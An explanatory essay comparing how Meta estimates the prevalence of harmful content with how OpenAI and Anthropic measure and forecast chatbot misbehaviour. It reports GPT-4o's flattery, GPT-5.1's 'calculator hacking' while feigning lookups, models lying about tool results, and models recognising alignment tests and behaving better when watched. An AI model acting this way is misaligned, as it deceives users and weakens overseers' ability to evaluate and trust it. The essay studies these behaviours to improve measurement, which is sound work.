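Facebook and OpenAI both gave more weight to a signal of users' approval or interest. The main results of their tests looked good partly because the tests measured the same kind of signal. At both companies, some employees noticed a problem before managers acted.

There is nevertheless a strong case that these were different kinds of failure. Facebook had made MSI a company goal, and Zuckerberg was unwilling to extend a promising remedy if it lowered MSI. OpenAI used thumbs-up data as one of several ways to meet a standard it had already written down, and flattery violated that standard. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, whereas Facebook took more than two years to stop giving points for "angry" reactions. There was also less agreement at Facebook about what counted as a fault. Some employees argued that anger is a basic human emotion and could be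 essential to protests against corrupt governments.

OpenAI's problem was also easier to fix. Restoring the old model immediately brought back its old behaviour, but changing Facebook's ranking weights could not make publishers and political parties immediately forget what they had learned. OpenAI's quick response is therefore only partly evidence of better judgement, especially since users' approval had led it to release the update despite its testers' doubts.

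The two companies' incentives could also become more alike. Facebook earned nearly all of its $86 billion revenue in 2020 from advertising, which gave it a reason to protect engagement. A chatbot company that sells advertising, or charges for each exchange, also gains when conversations last longer. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it cares more about being helpful than about time spent or clicks. However, its account of the GPT-4o update lists usage patterns among the results it examines in A/B tests, so it still needs a way to tell whether people return because ChatGPT helped them or because it flattered them.

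Neither of OpenAI's two accounts of the update mentions Facebook, and A/B tests and thumbs-up buttons are too common to show that OpenAI took them from any particular platform. Academic research does provide a documented link between platform ranking and AI safety. The Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, which works on AI safety, funded Milli and colleagues' Twitter study. It is also the workplace of Stray, who led the experiment with five alternative rankings.

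## Estimating how often harm occurs at Meta and OpenAI

OpenAI's users noticed ChatGPT's flattery within days because so many of them encountered it. Most serious harms are much rarer, and complaints are a poor guide to whether they are becoming more common. Since 2018, Facebook has published estimates of prevalence, the share of views that showed content breaking its rules. In October 2025, OpenAI published estimates of how many ChatGPT users show possible signs of a mental health crisis. Both companies look for a few cases among thousands, so even rare labelling mistakes can distort their estimates.

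### Why Meta counts views

Meta's *Prevalence* defines a view as a post appearing on someone's screen or a person clicking to enlarge a photo or video. Each post counts once per view, so a post that nobody sees adds nothing to prevalence. Google weighted its sample of advertised sites in a similar way. Meta assumes that harm is proportional to views, so within each category, such as hate speech, a view of the mildest violation counts as much as a view of the worst.

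Meta estimated that bullying and harassment accounted for 0.11% to 0.12% of Facebook views in the last quarter of 2021, and hate speech for 0.02% to 0.03%.

A small share of views can still affect many people. Claims Journal's *Meta Survey Found 19% of Young Teens on Instagram Report Unwanted Nude* (2026) describes a 2021 survey in which 19% of Instagram users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted nude images. Late that year, Meta estimated that only 0.02% to 0.03% of Instagram views showed nudity or sexual activity that broke its rules. Both figures could be right. If a teenager sees 1,000 posts and 0.025% of views are violations, spread evenly, the chance of seeing at least one is

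1 − (1 − 0.00025)^1,000 = about 22%.

The two figures also cover different things. Meta's prevalence figure leaves out private messages, and teenagers may object to images that the rules allow. In a deposition, Adam Mosseri, who runs Instagram, called self-reported surveys "notoriously problematic".

### Sampling the views

Meta samples views of posts and has reviewers check each post in full. For some kinds of violation, it uses stratified sampling, as Google did with ads, taking more samples where violations are more likely. If violations were more common in Facebook's Groups than in its main feed, for example, Meta would sample more views from Groups.

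Suppose a company classes 1% of its views as high-risk and the rest as low-risk, and reviewers label a sample from each.

| | Share of all views | Share of sample that violates | Contribution to prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk | 1% | 2% | 0.0200% |
| Low-risk | 99% | 0.02% | 0.0198% |
| Total | 100% | | 0.0398% |

The company has to weight each group's result by that group's share of all views, which gives an estimate of about 0.04%, or 4 views in 10,000. If reviewers labelled 2,000 high-risk views and 18,000 low-risk ones, they would find about 44 violations. Dividing 44 by 20,000 would give 0.22%, more than five times the weighted estimate.

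With those 20,000 labels, the 95% range around the estimate would run from about 0.02% to 0.06%. A simple random sample would need about 34,000 labels to be as precise. Taking half the sample from the high-risk group would lose this advantage, because the low-risk group contains about half of all violating views and would get too few labels. Meta often publishes ranges only 0.01 percentage points wide, which would take about 360,000 labels in this example.

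Reviewers find too few examples of the rarest violations to estimate their prevalence, so Meta publishes only an upper limit. In the simplest case, a random sample of *n* views contains no violations, and the 95% upper limit is about 3/*n*. If prevalence were higher than that, over 95% of such samples would contain at least one violation. A sample of 6,000 views with no violations gives a limit of 0.05%, the figure Meta published for terrorist propaganda on Facebook in late 2021. The true prevalence could have been 0.04% or 0.0001%. Meta warns that small changes in an upper limit may not reflect a real change. It published no prevalence figure for child sexual exploitation.

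### Mistakes by the people who label the sample

Sampling error shrinks as the sample grows, but labelling error does not. Suppose the raters in the example recognise every violation but wrongly mark 0.1% of innocent views as violations. The company would then measure

0.04% + (0.1% × 99.96%) = about 0.14%.

If 0.04% of views contain violations and raters wrongly flag one in every thousand innocent views, the estimate more than triples to about 0.14%, and about 70% of the views counted as violations are innocent. A larger sample would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct this bias. Missed violations change the estimate less. If raters overlooked half of them and made no other mistakes, the estimate would fall from 0.04% to 0.02%.

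In 2022, Meta said at least two people labelled every sampled view. Its current guide says only that it "may" use two, with a third to break ties. If each person wrongly marked 0.1% of innocent views and their mistakes were independent, the final decision would be wrong for about three innocent views in a million. But people who follow the same unclear guideline, or lack the same context, will often make the same mistake.

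Measured prevalence can change when reviewers label samples differently. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram appeared to rise from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025. Meta attributed the rise to changes in reviewers' training and workflows that affected their labelling. If the new labels are right, reviewers had previously missed roughly a third of the violations. But the figure would have risen by the same amount if reviewers now wrongly marked one more view in every 3,000 as a violation. Senior reviewers could check which explanation is right by relabelling some of the old sample and some of the new one, but Meta's announcement does not mention such a comparison.

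Meta has given similar explanations several times:

- Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in violent content on Facebook to better training of the people who label samples.
- Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes an earlier rise in nudity on Instagram to better measurement and states that views of it did not actually increase.
- Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) attributes increases in several categories largely to changes in reviewers' training and workflows.

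These changes make long-term comparisons unreliable. Meta's figure for nudity on Instagram was about four times higher in late 2025 than in late 2021, but outsiders cannot tell how much of the increase is real.

Errors can also come from the sampling software or the calculation. Meta's *Corrections and adjustments* lists a bug, fixed in 2024, that had added a small amount of irrelevant data to the samples but had not significantly changed the results. Meta also once raised a published estimate for violent content on Facebook from 0.05–0.06% to about 0.07%.

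### Two outside reviews

Facebook commissioned seven academics, including specialists in law, criminology and economics, to review its figures. The group, called the Data Transparency Advisory Group, published its report in May 2019. According to Princeton University's *Facebook Data Transparency Advisory Group Releases Final Report* (2019), Facebook paid the members a fixed fee before they began, so the payment did not depend on their conclusions.

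The group questioned Facebook's engineers and studied confidential descriptions of how the company sampled and labelled content. It judged prevalence a reasonable measure and compared it to crime statistics. As Plumb reports in *An Independent Report on How We Measure Content Moderation*, the group also found Facebook's process for auditing its reviewers well designed, "if executed as described", but it could not check whether Facebook followed the process. According to Facebook's *Exploring feedback from data and governance experts* (2019), members had no access to user data and did not audit the data behind the figures or the labelling.

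One of the group's 15 recommendations was that Facebook publish the share of posts that break its rules, as well as the share of views that go to those posts. Facebook replied that it could not reliably estimate the share of posts from its sample of views. A post with a million views is a million times likelier to enter that sample than a post with one view, so the calculation would have to give the less popular post a million times as much weight. A few obscure posts could then greatly change the estimate, and posts that nobody saw would never appear in the sample. Facebook decided that a separate labelling effort to measure the share of posts was not a priority. Without that share, outsiders cannot use prevalence to work out Meta's recall.

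The group also recommended publishing accuracy rates. Facebook objected that reasonable people disagree about ambiguous posts. In December 2025, Meta published its first worldwide figures for the precision of its removals.

The accounting firm EY carried out the second review. Its opinion, dated May 2022, appears in Meta's *Report of Management on the Internal Controls Over the Calculation and Reporting*. EY examined Meta's internal controls and checked whether the company had calculated its figures for the last quarter of 2021 according to its own criteria. It concluded that Meta had stated the figures fairly "in all material respects".

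EY said explicitly that it gave no opinion on Meta's policies or on how Meta identified and labelled violations. An auditor with the same scope could therefore approve the 0.14% in the earlier example if the company had calculated it correctly, even though the labels were wrong. EY also warned that different but acceptable measurement techniques could give materially different results.

To check the labels, outsiders would need to label a sample of views themselves, and neither review did this. Science Feedback, a fact-checking organisation, and its partners avoided relying on platforms' labels by collecting their own data on misinformation. Science Feedback's *What our second measurement says about misinformation on major platforms in Europe* reports consistent results from two rounds of measurement on six large platforms in four European countries. Other outside counts don't measure prevalence.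 Hutchinson (2026), in *Meta’s lax community standards have led to increased harassment*, reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found that hateful comments on Facebook had quadrupled since 2025. Meta's figures don't rule this out, because a count of comments does not show how many people saw them.

### Measuring with AI

In March 2026, Meta announced that it was starting to use AI to help measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. AI can label far more views than people can, which would narrow the published ranges. Meta could also run a new model on old samples to separate real trends from changes in labelling.

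The measuring model may make the same mistakes as the models that remove posts. Suppose people would otherwise see 100 violating views, and an enforcement model prevents 60 of them but misses the posts behind the other 40. If a similar measuring model misses 30 of those 40 views, prevalence will appear to have fallen by 90% when it has fallen by 60%. YouTube's figures for borderline videos have the same weakness if it used one model for both jobs.

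Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) credits language models with reducing the prevalence of nudity on Facebook from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Its overview does not say whether language models also labelled the samples used to estimate prevalence. The fall could be entirely real, but samples labelled by people would be stronger evidence of it.

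### OpenAI's estimates

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) gives estimates for three kinds of conversation. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* converts OpenAI's estimated shares of users into numbers of people, based on 800 million weekly users.

| Possible signs of | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People per week |
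|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 560,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.2 million |

Some people belong to more than one group. The user figure for suicide covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs of suicidal thoughts. The share of users also depends on the period measured, because each user counts once however many messages they send. If different people are in crisis from week to week, the share over a year would be higher than the share over a week.

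OpenAI warns in a footnote that its detection system has to accept some false alarms to achieve useful recall. It compares the problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, the same rate as the violations in the earlier example of a million posts, where most flags were wrong. "Prevalence" has long been a standard term in medicine, so OpenAI's use of the word is not evidence that it borrowed the method from Meta.

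OpenAI does not state in the footnote how many mistakes the system makes or whether OpenAI corrected for them. The 0.07% is hard to interpret if it is simply the share of users the system flagged. If the system caught 90% of real cases and wrongly flagged 0.05% of other users, the true share would be about 0.02%, or 180,000 people. If it raised no false alarms but missed half the real cases, the true share would be 0.14%, or 1.1 million people. OpenAI may have adjusted its estimate by having people check a sample, but it has not published the details.

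OpenAI also asked clinicians to judge whether ChatGPT's answers were desirable, and they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Two clinicians who each approved half the answers at random would agree 50% of the time, so this level of agreement leaves considerable room to dispute OpenAI's finding that GPT-5 gave 39% to 52% fewer undesirable answers than GPT-4o in difficult conversations. The agreement rate does not show how accurate the 0.07% estimate is, because the clinicians were not judging whether users were ill.

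### Objections to OpenAI's figures

OpenAI calls these conversations extremely rare, but critics point to the absolute numbers. Percentages are useful for comparing models, but a company needs the number of people affected to decide how much help to provide. Neither figure shows whether ChatGPT caused the distress. Platformer notes that 12.6% of Americans aged 18 to 25 had serious thoughts of suicide in 2024, so many users would have such thoughts without a chatbot.

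Clinical studies can examine individual cases more closely. Dolan (2026), in *“AI psychosis” appears rare but real*, reports on a study at one large medical centre, where 61% of the cases that researchers classed as "AI psychosis" were first psychotic episodes. This suggests who may be most vulnerable, but a study of patients at one hospital cannot measure how common the problem is among ChatGPT users.

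Another objection is that OpenAI disclosed too little of its method. It gave no sample sizes, error rates or ranges for its prevalence estimates. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published on the same day, contains test results but does not explain the estimates. In its mental health test, which another model graded, the share of acceptable answers rose from 27% to 93% between the August and October versions of GPT-5. OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it cautions that the test's error rates do not represent ordinary use.

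OpenAI also estimates that undesirable answers in real mental health conversations fell by 65%, but does not say how common they were before. A 65% reduction could be a drop from 20% to 7% or from 2% to 0.7%, and the first would leave ten times as many undesirable answers.

OpenAI also did not report an outside check of its counts. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal answers, rated responses or gave advice, but this was not an audit of the prevalence estimates. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* quotes Steven Adler, who led safety projects at OpenAI until late 2024 and had warned that AI companies are more inclined to publish findings that reflect well on them. OpenAI did publish figures that attracted criticism, and its numbers could still be accurate, but they have had less outside scrutiny than Meta's had by 2022.

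Platformer hoped OpenAI would release new data within six months or a year, to show whether its changes had made these harms less common. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published four months later, reported more than 900 million weekly users and new tests that simulate long conversations, but no new prevalence estimates. OpenAI had also cautioned that later estimates might not be comparable with the first, because its definitions and methods would change. OpenAI would need to apply the old and new methods to the same conversations to avoid the problem Meta had with Instagram.

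### Anthropic's count of harmful conversations

Anthropic has published more detail about its measurements. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) searched about 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025 for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed clearly irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest on a four-level scale from none to severe.

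The most common severe problem was potential distortion of reality, which includes cases where Claude confirmed a delusion or supplied invented information. It occurred in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. About 1 in 300 conversations showed signs of a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 with potential distortion of reality and 300,000 with signs of a severely vulnerable user.

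These rates are not comparable with OpenAI's. OpenAI counts users and messages, while Anthropic counts conversations. OpenAI's 0.07% also measures signs of illness in the user, whereas Anthropic's 0.076% measures how Claude responded. If Claude responded well to a person with delusions, that person could count towards a figure like OpenAI's but not towards Anthropic's.

Sharma and colleagues published their instructions to the models and compared the models' ratings with human ones. The first stage kept almost 90% of the conversations that mattered, and missing the rest probably lowered the final figures somewhat. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of the human rating. This test is lenient for estimating severe cases, because a "moderate" conversation that the model rated "severe" counts as a success. With 1.5 million conversations, sampling error is only about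 0.004 percentage points either way. But if the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,000 as severe, about two-thirds of the 0.076% would be false alarms.

The overall rate also depends on what people use Claude for. Moderate or severe problems appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use. If programmers started using Claude more, the overall rate would fall even if Claude gave the same relationship advice. Facebook's advisory group had recommended separate prevalence figures for different groups, which would help show such shifts.

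Sharma and colleagues also found that moderate and severe problems became more common between late 2024 and late 2025 in conversations on which users had sent feedback. They do not attribute the rise to any particular model, because the kinds of people who send feedback may have changed too. Users gave conversations with these problems a thumbs-up more often than average, so a company that relied on ratings alone could mistake the increase for an improvement.

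## Predicting the effect of a change from past traffic

Prevalence estimates measure harm that has already reached users, but a company deciding whether to release a new ranking or model wants to know its effect in advance. By 2010, engineers in online news and advertising had found ways to partly predict such effects from records of what their old systems had done. OpenAI now uses a related method to forecast how often a new model will misbehave.

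### Why live tests were not enough

An A/B test is the simplest way to find out what a change does, but live tests are slow and expensive. In *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems*, Bottou, Peters and colleagues (2012) report that testing a change to advertising on Microsoft's search engine, Bing, typically took a couple of months, and engineers had to build a complete version of the change first. They could split users into two groups at random, but could not easily do the same with advertisers, because advertisers compete in the same auctions.

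Ordinary traffic records are easy to collect but can mislead. Bottou and colleagues studied whether an attractive ad at the top of the page affects clicks on the ad below it. In a sample of 4,000 pages, users clicked the second ad 7.5% of the time when Bing's estimated click rate for the top ad was high, and 6.2% when it was low. The result reversed when the researchers separated the pages by Bing's estimate for the second ad. Among second ads with low estimates, the click rates were 4.8% under a high-estimate top ad and 5.1% under a low-estimate one. Among those with high estimates, they were 15.6% and 18.1%. The most likely explanation is that people who are shopping click more on every ad, and Bing's estimates are higher for all the ads shown to them. Some other difference between the pages could reverse the result again.

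If a system makes some of its choices at random, those choices don't depend on who the user is or what they want. Engineers can then use the records to estimate what a different system would have achieved.

### Replaying visits at Yahoo

Yahoo's front page gave its most prominent position to one news story, chosen from a pool of about 20. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) is about how to compare ways of choosing that story. Yahoo's log recorded whether a visitor clicked the story on display, but not whether the same visitor would have clicked a different one. The researchers could have built a simulation of visitors' behaviour, but any mistakes in it would have affected the comparison.

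Instead, Yahoo showed randomly chosen stories to some of its visitors. The researchers then tested a new algorithm on the log of those visits:

1. Take the next visit and find out which story the new algorithm would have shown.
2. If Yahoo really showed that story, keep the visit and record whether the visitor clicked.
3. If Yahoo showed a different story, discard the visit.

The click rate among the remaining visits is a fair estimate of the new algorithm's click rate, because chance alone determined which visits remained. But the method wastes most of the data. With 20 stories to choose from, only about one event in 20 remains, so the 40 million events that Yahoo logged over ten days in November 2009 would shrink to about 2 million. Visitors also see random stories, which are on average less interesting than well-chosen ones.

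Li and colleagues checked the method against an algorithm that was choosing stories for other visitors over the same ten days. The estimated click rates were very close to the real ones, both for individual stories and for each day as a whole. They had to correct for repeated views, because people may lose interest in a story they have already seen several times, and visitors who got random stories rarely saw the same one repeatedly. They therefore counted a run of views of one story by one person as a single view.

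### Weighting clicks at Bing

Bottou and colleagues used a method called importance weighting, which does not require every choice to be equally likely. It counts each past result more heavily if the new system would make that choice more often than the old one did, and less heavily if it would make it less often:

predicted click rate = (1/*n*) × Σ *y* × (new probability / old probability),

where *n* is the number of times the old system showed an ad, *y* is 1 if the user clicked and 0 if not, and Σ means adding up over all *n* showings. Suppose the old system chose ad A 80% of the time and ad B 20% of the time, and engineers want to know what would happen if it chose them equally often.

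| | Ad A | Ad B |
|---|---|---|
| Times shown | 800 | 200 |
| Clicks | 40 | 20 |
| Weight | 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 | 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 |
| Weighted clicks | 25 | 50 |

The weighted clicks add up to 75 in 1,000 showings, so the new system should get clicks 7.5% of the time, compared with 6% for the old one. In this case, averaging the two ads' click rates of 5% and 10% gives the same answer. The formula becomes useful when the probabilities differ from page to page, because each showing then gets its own weight.

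Bing tried the method on its "reserve", the minimum score an ad needs to appear above the search results. For five weeks, it multiplied the reserve on each of 22 million pages by a random number, usually between 0.52 and 1.74. From these records, the team could estimate how many ads, clicks and dollars any multiplier in that range would have produced. As a check, Bing reduced the reserve by about 18% on a separate group of pages, and the results closely matched the prediction. The random variation slightly increased the number of ads above the results but had no significant effect on clicks or revenue.

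### Choices the old system rarely made

The method breaks down when the new system would often do something the old one almost never did. Suppose the old system showed ad A 998 times, with 50 clicks, and ad B only twice. If the new system would show ad B half the time, the weight for ad B is 0.5/0.002 = 250, so the prediction depends almost entirely on what two people did. If the true click rate for ad B is still 10%, there are three possible results: neither person clicks, one does, or both do.

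| Clicks on ad B | Chance of this happening | Predicted click rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 2.5% |
| 1 | 18% | 27.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 52.5% |

The right answer is still 7.5%, and the predictions average to that, but each one is far from it. If the old system had never shown ad B, the records would contain no information about that ad.

Bottou and colleagues deal with this by discarding results whose weights are too large and giving a range instead of a single number. With the results for ad B discarded, the records show only that ad A would contribute 2.5 percentage points to the click rate. Half of users would see ad B, and they might never click or always click, so the overall click rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 52.5%. This range is too wide to guide a decision. More records from the same system would hardly narrow it, so the engineers need to show ad B more often.

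Even an accurate prediction leaves out how people respond over time. The Bing team asked what would have happened "without incurring user or advertiser reactions". A lower reserve may bring in more money this week, but users who see too many irrelevant ads learn to ignore them or switch to another search engine. Bottou and colleagues therefore recommend tracking other measures too, such as human judgements of ad relevance.

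### Replaying conversations at OpenAI

Bing needed weights because nobody can calculate whether a user would have clicked a different ad. When engineers can calculate every step between a change and its result, they can run the new system on old inputs without weights. For example, they test software that recognises objects in photographs by running it on old photographs whose contents they already know.

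A chatbot's answers belong in this second category, since a developer can give an old conversation to a new model and see what it writes. It doesn't matter if the old model never gave a similar answer. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI turned this into a forecast:

1. Take a random sample of recent ChatGPT conversations, without names or other identifying details. Cut each one off after a message from the user, which removes the old model's answer and everything that followed.
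2. Have the new model write the next answer.
3. Search the new answers automatically for kinds of misbehaviour that OpenAI isn't yet tracking.
4. Have another model, GPT-5 Thinking, count the answers that fall into each of 20 known categories, such as hateful content or lying about what a tool found. The share in each category is the forecast.
5. After release, use the same grading model on real conversations and compare the results with the forecast.

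Williams and colleagues cite the Bing study as earlier work on this kind of question, in which engineers keep past circumstances fixed and change only the system. This is documented borrowing of the general approach from advertising, but not of the weighting formula.

The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 came from two weeks of GPT-5.4 traffic. OpenAI included only users who let it use their data to improve its models, and left out business accounts, temporary chats and conversations with attached files. The forecasts therefore cover only part of what people do with ChatGPT.

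### How accurate the forecasts were

The results for GPT-5.4 varied widely between categories. The table gives a selection, in cases per 100,000 answers.

| Category | Previous model | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
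| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools three times as often as the previous model. But it also predicted a small fall in answers that encourage emotional reliance, and those answers more than doubled. Across all the models, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026).

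In the best-known result, the method correctly predicted whether the rate of a type of disallowed content would rise or fall 92% of the time, or in 12 of 13 cases. This counts only cases where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. OpenAI's existing test, which uses difficult prompts that led earlier models to misbehave, got 7 of the 13 right. Three of its six misses concerned extremist content, where the test had found no failures in any of the models and so could not predict a change. With small changes included, the new method got 20 of 27 right and the old one 16. For large changes in all 20 categories, including forms of dishonesty that the difficult prompts do not cover, the new method was right 84% of the time.

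The simulation was less successful against a much simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the last one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation came closer to the actual rate in 11 of 20 categories but was no better on average. It did better in the 11 categories where the rate changed substantially, coming closer in 8 of them, and these are the changes a company most needs to know about before a release.

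Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts came close to real predictions, because the team made the others after the fact. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, before anyone on the team had looked at the results. The March forecasts were not significantly better than either alternative. The April forecasts beat the difficult prompts, but the advantage was barely significant after the team corrected errors in the comparison. The method seems promising, but its first test made fully in advance will have to come from later models.

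GPT-5.1 had learned to use its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had looked something up. This "calculator hacking" was the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knew of in ChatGPT during the period. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release using past traffic, the automatic search found it, so OpenAI could have known about it before the release. But the forecast for GPT-5.4 was too low by a factor of 21.

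To find out why, the team had GPT-5.4 respond again in its own past conversations with users. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates. The simulated rates differed, and this mismatch accounted for most of the error in the worst forecasts. The likely cause was that the simulation ran the model through different software from ChatGPT's, which OpenAI says it has since fixed. Without the mismatch, the largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5.

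An accurate forecast also doesn't show that the grades are correct, because the same model grades both the simulated and the real answers and may make the same mistakes in both. To detect some kinds of dishonesty, the grader depends on the new model's reasoning, so it may miss them if future models reason less openly.

### Tests that models can recognise

A chatbot can sometimes tell that it is being tested, and may behave better as a result. Replaying real conversations also reduces this problem, which Yahoo and Bing never had. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, report that it has already affected the results of alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. Ivanov, in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, quotes Anthropic's account of tests on Claude Opus 4.6 by Apollo Research, a company that looks for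 deceptive behaviour in AI models. Apollo found no egregious misbehaviour, but the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought the results provided little evidence.

Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a mixture of real conversations, simulated ones and standard tests, and asked it to pick out the tests. It identified at least 98.9% of each kind of standard test. The clues were often obvious, such as a question written in the style of an exam or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". It also labelled 5.4% of real conversations as tests, many of them from people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork. It labelled 5.1% of simulated conversations as tests, so it could hardly tell them from real ones.

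A model that can recognise a test when asked may not think about it unprompted, so the team also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being tested for alignment. These remarks appeared in 1.2% to 26.8% of answers in two groups of alignment tests, but in 0.018% of real conversations. The rate in simulated conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate in real conversations.

### A version for outsiders

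Researchers outside OpenAI cannot replay its private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested whether they could use WildChat instead, a public collection of a million conversations from 2023 and 2024, donated by people in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They had five newer OpenAI models write new final answers for about 100,000 of these conversations, then compared the rates of misbehaviour in 19 categories with those in real ChatGPT use.

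The estimates were typically wrong by a factor of about three. In a direct comparison on three models, Williams and colleagues found that estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent private conversations. Predictions from WildChat about which of two models would behave better were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These results are modest, but the WildChat conversations were two to three years old, most were very short, and about 3% contained only a greeting. GPT-5.1 still engaged in calculator hacking about as often on these conversations as in real use, even though the behaviour did not exist when people wrote the messages.

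The method worked much worse for six categories related to agents, which use tools and carry out tasks in several steps, with errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. Outsiders also usually can't see a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, and had a larger effect on detecting answers that conceal uncertainty.

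Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies, with OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking as the judge. For the 11 models that also appeared in published results from Petri, Anthropic's tool for generating alignment tests, the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs in the same order. The judge might favour OpenAI's models. Replacing it with OpenAI's o3 hardly changed the ranking, but o3 could have the same bias, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

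An outsider can produce such estimates but cannot check them, because only the developer knows how its model behaves in real use. Nobody has yet shown that WildChat predicts the behaviour of other companies' models as well as it does OpenAI's. It may predict them less well, because all its conversations were originally held with ChatGPT's models.

### What past conversations leave out

OpenAI simulates a single answer, so the forecast does not include how the user would have replied. This resembles Bing's assumption that users and advertisers would not react. ChatGPT's April 2025 update had looked good in an A/B test. Replay might have revealed its flattery if a grader had been checking for it, but could not have shown whether flattered users would come back for more advice or act on what they had heard. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in early experiments, but this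 did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

Past conversations also can't include requests that people won't make until a new model can handle them. Ordinary use changes too. In a typical category, the rate of misbehaviour varied more over the months one model was in use than between one model and the next, though OpenAI's adjustments to the models during those months may explain some of this. Using only the most recent conversations should help with gradual changes, but not with a feature that nobody has used yet.

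Very rare failures are unlikely to appear in the sample. OpenAI does not expect the method to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more heavily from risky conversations and correcting for the oversampling afterwards, as Google did with ads and Meta does with posts.

Agents are the hardest case because their answers include actions. If a new model replays a task with access to the real systems, it might delete files or leak a password, causing the harm that the test is meant to predict. OpenAI therefore has another model simulate the systems' responses. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff, the simulator could consult the original conversation, a copy of the code from that time, records of past tool responses, and read-only versions of online services. GPT-5.4 then tried to tell the simulated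 work from the real work. It mistook the simulation for real work 11.6% of the time when the simulator lacked these aids and 49.5% of the time, close to chance, when it had them. However, GPT-5.4 also produced the simulated responses, and the team had tuned the simulator's instructions to pass this test, so another judge might have noticed more differences.

The digital bank Nubank also avoids letting tests touch live systems. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) describes how it tests its customer-service agents in simulated conversations, where any tool that could change something returns a made-up response. A batch of 100 conversations takes less than ten minutes, and the tests have exposed faults such as failed tool calls. But they cannot show what the agents' actions would do to the bank's real systems.

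OpenAI still uses the method alongside other checks, and its GPT-6 Astra system card includes forecasts based on its employees' coding work. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that a model designed to work alone for long periods misbehaved in ways that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed, and that staff discovered this only because OpenAI had first released the model to a limited group of employees and monitored it.

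## Using a comment-toxicity score to test language models

OpenAI's forecasts need a grader, because nobody can read a million new answers. In the early 2020s, researchers testing language models often used Perspective API as a grader. This free content moderation tool from Google's Jigsaw unit scores comments for toxicity. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) surveys 241 papers that use or study the tool. Of these, 61 used it to evaluate language models and 29 used it to filter their training data. This is a clear case of documented borrowing, because the researchers used the moderation tool itself.

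### What a score of 0.8 means

Perspective grew out of a project by Jigsaw and the Wikimedia Foundation. In *Ex Machina*, Wulczyn, Thain and Dixon (2016) collected human labels for more than 100,000 Wikipedia comments and trained a classifier to find personal attacks about as well as three crowd workers combined. Jigsaw launched Perspective in 2017. According to Jigsaw's *Case Studies*, The New York Times had enough moderators to allow comments on only about 10% of its articles, and it used Perspective's scores to help them cover more.

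Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable one that is "likely to make someone leave a discussion". According to a copy of Jigsaw's documentation published by ModsysML, between 3 and 10 raters judged each training comment, and a comment that 6 out of 10 raters called toxic was labelled 0.6. A score of 0.8 means that about 8 in 10 readers would call the comment toxic. Because the score does not measure severity, a mild insult that everyone recognises can score higher than a veiled threat that half of readers miss.

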